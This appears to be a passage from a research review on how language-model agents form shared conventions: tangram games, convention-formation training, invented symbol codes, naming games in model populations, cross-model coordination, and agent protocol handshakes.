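Two copies of a model might use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because each would have chosen those words anyway. Measuring overlap within a pair can't distinguish these explanations. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tackled the problem by splicing together rounds from different pairs:

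1. Take a round in which one pair identifies a particular tangram.
2. Find a round in which a different pair identifies the same tangram at about the same point in its game, if possible with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Put such rounds together to form an artificial pair, whose members have both described the figure before but never to each other.
4. Compare word overlap in the artificial pairs with overlap in the real ones.

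If a shared history matters, overlap should be lower in the artificial pairs. Wang and colleagues applied the test to 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and to recordings of 42 human pairs. They calculated the share of turns that contained at least one expression used by both members of the pair, counting close variants as the same.

The average was 0.979 in real GPT-5 pairs and 0.982 in artificial ones. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression, and the odds of one were 6.85 times as high as in artificial ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agents coordinate without forming conceptual pacts.

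The result shows that high overlap between AI partners is poor evidence of an agreement. The result is weaker evidence that no agreement exists, because the measure could hardly have detected one. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words or word fragments, against seven for people, and two descriptions that long will nearly always share an expression. If one pair had privately agreed on "the batman" but added fifty words of geometric description, their score would have been close to 1 with or without the agreement.

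The GPT-5 agents also had little history to use. A session ended as soon as an agent revealed the letters that identified a piece, so each pair described a piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But the difference already appeared the second time a piece came up, when people shortened their descriptions by 47% and GPT-5 by 4%.

The human result may be somewhat inflated, because real human pairs played about 78 rounds on average, while artificial pairs had about ten and therefore fewer chances to use the same expression. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, with 20 rounds for real pairs and 12 for artificial ones.

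Jones and colleagues have a good argument that AI partners really reach agreement. Copies of GPT-5 playing together failed on almost half the figures in the first block and on hardly any by the fourth. If they had understood each other only because they described figures alike, they should have been accurate from the beginning, so they must have learned something during the game. They could have learned what their partner meant by each description, but they could also have learned how to describe and recognise tangrams in general.

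Each study's findings may therefore hold for its own game. Wang and colleagues' agents reasoned at length about figures that differed in colour as well as shape, and they succeeded in 95% of rounds. Their descriptions were good enough that they had little need of a pact. The agents in the other study reasoned less and had to tell apart figures that all resembled people.

Changing partners partway through a game would be a more direct test. Two copies of a model would play several blocks under instructions to be brief, so that their labels couldn't succeed just by being long. For the last block, the director would play with one of three matchers.

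| Matcher in the last block | Practice with these figures | Knows this pair's history |
|---|---|---|
| The original partner | Yes | Yes |
| A copy that has played with someone else | Yes | No |
| A copy that has never played | No | No |

If the original partner understood the labels much better than the equally practised copy, the code would depend on the pair's history. If both did equally well, the copies would simply be describing and interpreting things alike. A difference between the practised copy and the new one would show the effect of practice.

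The director's behaviour with a new partner would also show whether it keeps track of who shares its code. A person who meets a new partner goes back to a longer description. A model might form a code within an episode but then use it with everyone, even though only its old partner understands the labels. Wang and colleagues' splicing compares the wording of finished games, so it can't show whether a new partner would have understood the labels or whether the director would have adapted.

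### Training models to form conventions

Developers can train a model to shorten its descriptions when the history allows, instead of ordering it to be brief. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*. Their image-captioning network adjusted its parameters after every turn with a human speaker. When a long description succeeded, the network also learned from the phrases inside it, so after "two men are sitting on a bench" it could treat "two men" as referring to the same picture. The network got better at understanding its partner during the game.

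More recent methods train the model before the game to use the conversation so far, and don't change its parameters during the game. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (August 2025), Hua, Wang and Artzi took examples from 2,000 television scripts, using a program to find things that characters mentioned more than once, with a shorter phrase the second time. They then trained models on comparisons that favored the short phrase for a repeated mention. Other comparisons favored the long phrase for a first mention, so that the models wouldn't use a shorthand nobody had established yet. The models also learned to put a special marker before repeated mentions.

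To test them, the researchers used a game in which one language model repeatedly described everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them, and another had to guess which of four objects it meant. Ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often wrote longer messages as the game went on. After training, Google's Gemma model shortened its messages by 26% over six repetitions, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama shortened its messages by 14%. Both models became more accurate over the game.

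People's descriptions ended at about 17 characters, excluding the 35.5% of participants who kept changing theirs, apparently because many thought the rules required it. Hua and colleagues also tried prompts and examples in place of training, with poor results. Explicit instructions later worked with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that newer models follow such prompts better.

In October 2025, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, dispensed with human examples of shortening. They let two models play and rewarded the speaker for both success and brevity:

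1. At each turn, the speaker model writes four descriptions of the target.
2. A listener model sees the game so far and guesses the target from each description.
3. The shortest description that leads to a correct guess becomes the preferred one.
4. Training makes the speaker more likely to produce that description and less likely to produce those that were longer or failed.

Descriptions get shorter because the listener's knowledge grows. The procedure never compares a description with an earlier one, so it doesn't directly reward the speaker for shortening them. In the first block, "the dancer" may fail and a longer description may be preferred. Later, the listener has seen which figure the longer description meant, so "the dancer" succeeds and becomes the preferred choice.

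The trained speaker then played with new human partners. In tangram games, its messages became 29% shorter over the game while success rose by 27%. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. By the fourth time an image came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to models without the training.

The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer during the game. Training only for brevity made messages so uninformative that accuracy in photograph games with a simulated listener fell almost to chance.

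These results show that a person can learn a model's labels if the model uses them consistently and shortens them at a suitable pace. But the model was always the speaker, so it never had to adopt a label that a person had proposed, and many of GPT-5's exchanges with people failed at that step. Hua and colleagues also note that a good speaker sometimes has to return to a longer description when the listener seems confused. Games in which a person and a trained model take turns as director, and the person sometimes misunderstands, would test both abilities.

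## Language-model agents that agree on a code from scratch

Those partners could start from English, but other experiments give language models meaningless symbols, such as single letters, and keep the models' parameters fixed. The agents can then learn a partner's code only from their context, the text they receive before each reply, so any code they build together is an in-episode code.

### How memory affects an invented code

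In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini played a referential game for 200 rounds. The eight objects were red or blue, round or square, and small or large. In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender identified the target with a short string of letters. Both then learned the right answer. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

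Every agent could see its last 20 rounds. The researchers compared this basic memory with four extended versions, using a channel with 27 possible messages.

| Addition to the last 20 rounds | Success in rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|
| Public table of messages that had worked | 83% |
| None | 66% |
| Private notebook that the agent rewrote every round | 65% |
| Private list with ten slots and one edit per round | 53% |
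| The same list and a general note | 46% |

These are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little. The public table made it easier for the agents to agree on a code, because both could read the same record of what each message had meant. The lists did badly because old and contradictory entries piled up.

The notebook helped more with two other channels. With 25 possible messages, agents reached 87% with a notebook and 75% without one. With 64 messages, they reached 76% and 58%. Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory design matters more than the number of messages, but the notebook made no difference with eight or 27 messages.

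With exactly one message per object, both kinds of agent averaged 54%, and individual runs either did fairly well or stayed stuck. If a sender picked a message at random for each of the eight objects, the eight messages would all differ 29% of the time with 25 to choose from, but only 0.24% of the time with eight. These senders had instructions to avoid clashes, so they should do better than random choice. A sender with spare messages can also repair a clash by moving one object to an unused message, and a spare signal helped Barrett's urn players in a similar way.

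Agents could do fairly well with an ambiguous code. In the table's runs without a notebook, an average of six of the eight objects shared their usual message with another object. If they shared messages in pairs, the other object in a pair would be among the four candidates 3/7 of the time, and the receiver would then guess correctly half the time. An ideal receiver would still average 84% accuracy. Accuracy would be lower if all eight objects were always present.

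Most codes matched each message to a whole object. In one of the clearest exceptions, the sender's notebook listed separate letters for red, blue, circle, square and small, and the sender mainly combined colour with shape. The receiver still listed messages for whole objects, but the pair reached 88%. Some other senders with notebooks kept reusing old messages for new objects, so their receivers' past experience was misleading. The partners never changed, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could teach its code to a new partner.

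### Naming games in groups of models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the naming game for groups of 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two agents each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions but wasn't told that it was part of a group.

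The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2024 or earlier. Every model's groups settled on a common letter. All but the oldest model's groups did so within 15 population rounds, a unit of play that grows with group size. Groups of 200 took about as many population rounds as groups of 24.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference in their first choice. In a version with only Q and M, new Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time. But agents that had played M when their partner played Q, then Q when their partner played M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in this history, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. If agents treated the letters as interchangeable, the two rates would be equal. Differences like this add up as the agents interact, until most groups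 settle on the same letter.

The researchers then tested how easily a minority of committed agents could overturn an established name by always using the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on their less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

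Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game and reproduced a result they had seen in training. They also argue that the game makes agreement almost automatic, because agents keep the last name that worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team accepts that leakage could spoil some experiments but maintains that how groups reach agreement depends on the model and is a real group effect.

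Agents could also agree quickly because they all prefer the same names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with smaller open models. Ten of twelve models formed conventions in at least 90% of runs when every agent saw the ten names in the same order. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of the eight models in this test still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, so the shared order had sped up agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so a shared order can't explain their result, but shared preferences for particular letters still could.

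These preferences matter more in larger groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up study that simulated large groups using choice probabilities from four models. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. Two large groups of the same model could therefore share a word without any contact, whereas two groups of urn players would choose the same code only half the time.

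### Coordination between different models

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested whether language models can coordinate with strangers. Some agents chose each move during the game. Others, which the researchers call code agents, wrote a program for both players in advance. The researchers told the agents that their partner would be independent and asked them to make choices that would work with it.

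GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote six programs for every game. The table compares their average scores with the score that partners can get without a shared code.

| Game | Without a code | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
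| Ten rounds, shuffled signals | 50 | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Small card game, two equally good codes | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Small card game, one best code | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

In this version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can signal with the light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. Gemini's programs always used the same light code, so they scored a perfect 10 with one another, but they averaged −1.6 with other models' programs. Claude's programs averaged −7.5 even with one another. Each model's score with its own programs comes from only three pairs.

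Agents that chose their moves during the game also did poorly. In a test with four models and five games per pairing, copies of the same model averaged 4.5 points and mixed pairs averaged 2.9. Spending points to show the animal would have earned 5 every time. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it did this in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy. With that prompt, it instead always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

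Newer models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5 never paid to show the animal at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B nearly always paid.

### Defaults from shared training

In the card game where two codes have equal payoffs, the models did well because they shared a default. The first player has card 1 or card 2 and can signal with action A or C. The models matched the letters and numbers in order, using A for 1 and C for 2. Models trained on similar text can all default to this code.

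The same default caused problems in the other version of the card game, where the best code is A for 2 and C for 1. Some programs chose their code by the payoffs and others by alphabetical order, and programs from different models averaged less than the safe 8 points.

Models that pair signals with meanings by order can also choose different orders. In the ten-round signalling game, Alice sends Bob a square or a circle to tell him whether the correct lever is blue or red. One of Gemini's programs put both pairs of words in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. One of Grok's followed the order in the prompt, so a square meant blue. If neither adapts, this pair gets every round wrong and scores −100. Even partners that both use alphabetical order can disagree if they read the game in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze*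 (cat) in German.

Success between copies of a model is weak evidence that the model can communicate with unfamiliar partners, because copies share the same defaults. Pairing models from different companies is a harder test, but these models have also learned from much of the same human text. Giving each agent its own random labels removes more of this shared background.

In Hayler and colleagues' version with shuffled signals, Alice presses one of two buttons, and each button shows Bob one of two signals. The pairing stays the same for all ten rounds, but neither player knows which button shows which signal. Programs written by different models scored twice as much as in the ordinary version, though still barely more than the 50 points earned by always paying to reveal the lever. The improvement resembles the effect of channel permutation, since Bob has to learn the code during the game.

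The programs still differed in how they taught the code. In Gemini's, Alice signals the right lever from the start, and Bob sits out the first round and learns from it. In Grok's, Alice spends two rounds pressing the buttons in alphabetical order, regardless of which lever is right. Each method works when Alice and Bob run the same program. But if Grok's Alice teaches Gemini's Bob, he takes her first button press as a signal for the right lever and learns the wrong code half the time.

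### Levers with private numbers

The permuted-levers game tests whether players can coordinate without a code or common labels. In each of ten rounds, two players each pull one of five levers and score a point if they pick the same one. Each player sees the levers under a private, shuffled numbering, so one player's lever 1 may be the other's lever 4. After each round, each player sees which lever the other pulled, translated into their own numbering.

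No number is a useful meeting point, but the players can use their past choices to coordinate, as in Haller and Crawford's games. If each player tosses a coin after they pick different levers to decide whether to switch to the other's lever, they average 8.4 points over the ten rounds. When agents chose their moves during the game and played with a copy of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2.

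Two of the code agents' programs show what can go wrong. Both start with lever 1 and keep the same lever after a match. After a miss, DeepSeek's program always switches to the partner's lever, while Claude's program switches only if the partner's lever has a higher number than its own. Working through these rules gives the following averages.

| Pair | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude's program with itself | 2.0 |
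| DeepSeek's program with itself | 2.0 |
| Claude's program with DeepSeek's | 8.4 |

Partners that run the same program are at a disadvantage when they need to do different things. If two copies of Claude's program miss in round 1, both get a higher number and swap levers. Both then get a lower number and stay put for the rest of the game. Two copies of DeepSeek's program keep swapping. When the two programs play each other, Claude's stops after the first swap, and DeepSeek's swaps again and joins it. Across all five models, programs averaged 4.6 points with themselves and 5.5 with other models' programs.

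Hayler and colleagues also tried adding a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the cat-and-dog game, all 16 pairings of four models, including each model with a copy of itself, then scored exactly 5. But in the ten-round signalling game, the instruction lowered the score for two copies of Grok from 96 points to exactly 50, and for two copies of GPT-5.2 from 83 to exactly 50. The copies gave up points to reveal the lever every time, so telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions can also stop them from establishing a code when they have enough rounds to do so.

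### What an engineered handshake settles

Commercial agents rarely invent a code, because engineers write protocols for them, which are sets of formal rules for messages. Before the first task message, the agents go through a handshake, in which one finds out what the other can do and how to address it. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) measures this handshake in three protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) connect agents to each other. The times are for a simulated network where a round trip, meaning one request and its reply, takes 50 milliseconds.

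| Protocol | What the two sides exchange | Round trips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, versions up to 2025 | Version and features, a ready signal, list of tools | 3 | 230 ms |
| MCP, 2026 version | Version and features, list of tools | 2 | 122 ms |
| A2A | A card with the agent's identity, interfaces and skills | 1 | 61 ms |
| ACP | A list of agents and their descriptions | 1 | 62 ms |

With every protocol except the older MCP, a returning partner can use a stored copy of this information and skip the round trips altogether.

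During the handshake, the agents settle the format of their messages and each lists its own abilities. An agent that needs a translation tool can see if the other doesn't list one and look elsewhere. But agents may not check all of this information. In Varshney's tests, an A2A agent accepted a card listing protocol version 99.0.0 and completed its tasks without a warning, because A2A checks versions later, with each request.

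Agents that agree on a format can still misunderstand each other. Suppose a booking tool asks for a date as text and an agent sends "03/04/2026". The format is valid, but one side may mean 3 April and the other may read 4 March. To avoid this, the agents must rely on the tool's description and on what both have learned from human language. Varshney's test couldn't reveal such problems, because its only task was to return a message unchanged.

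Longer descriptions could prevent some misunderstandings, but they take up more of a language model's context. Each ability on the list took 24 to 107 tokens (words or word fragments), depending on the protocol. At 107 tokens each, a list of 200 abilities would fill 11% of a 200,000-token context before the agent reads its task.

Some protocols let agents work out more of this for themselves. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classified nine protocols and found that most offer several message formats that their designers defined in advance, while two let agents negotiate a format when they meet, which is closer to an establishment phase. Agora's agents negotiate in natural language, which its developers report takes thousands of tokens per pair. Varshney didn't test such negotiations, so the measurements don't show whether agents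 that negotiate a format also interpret its contents the same way.
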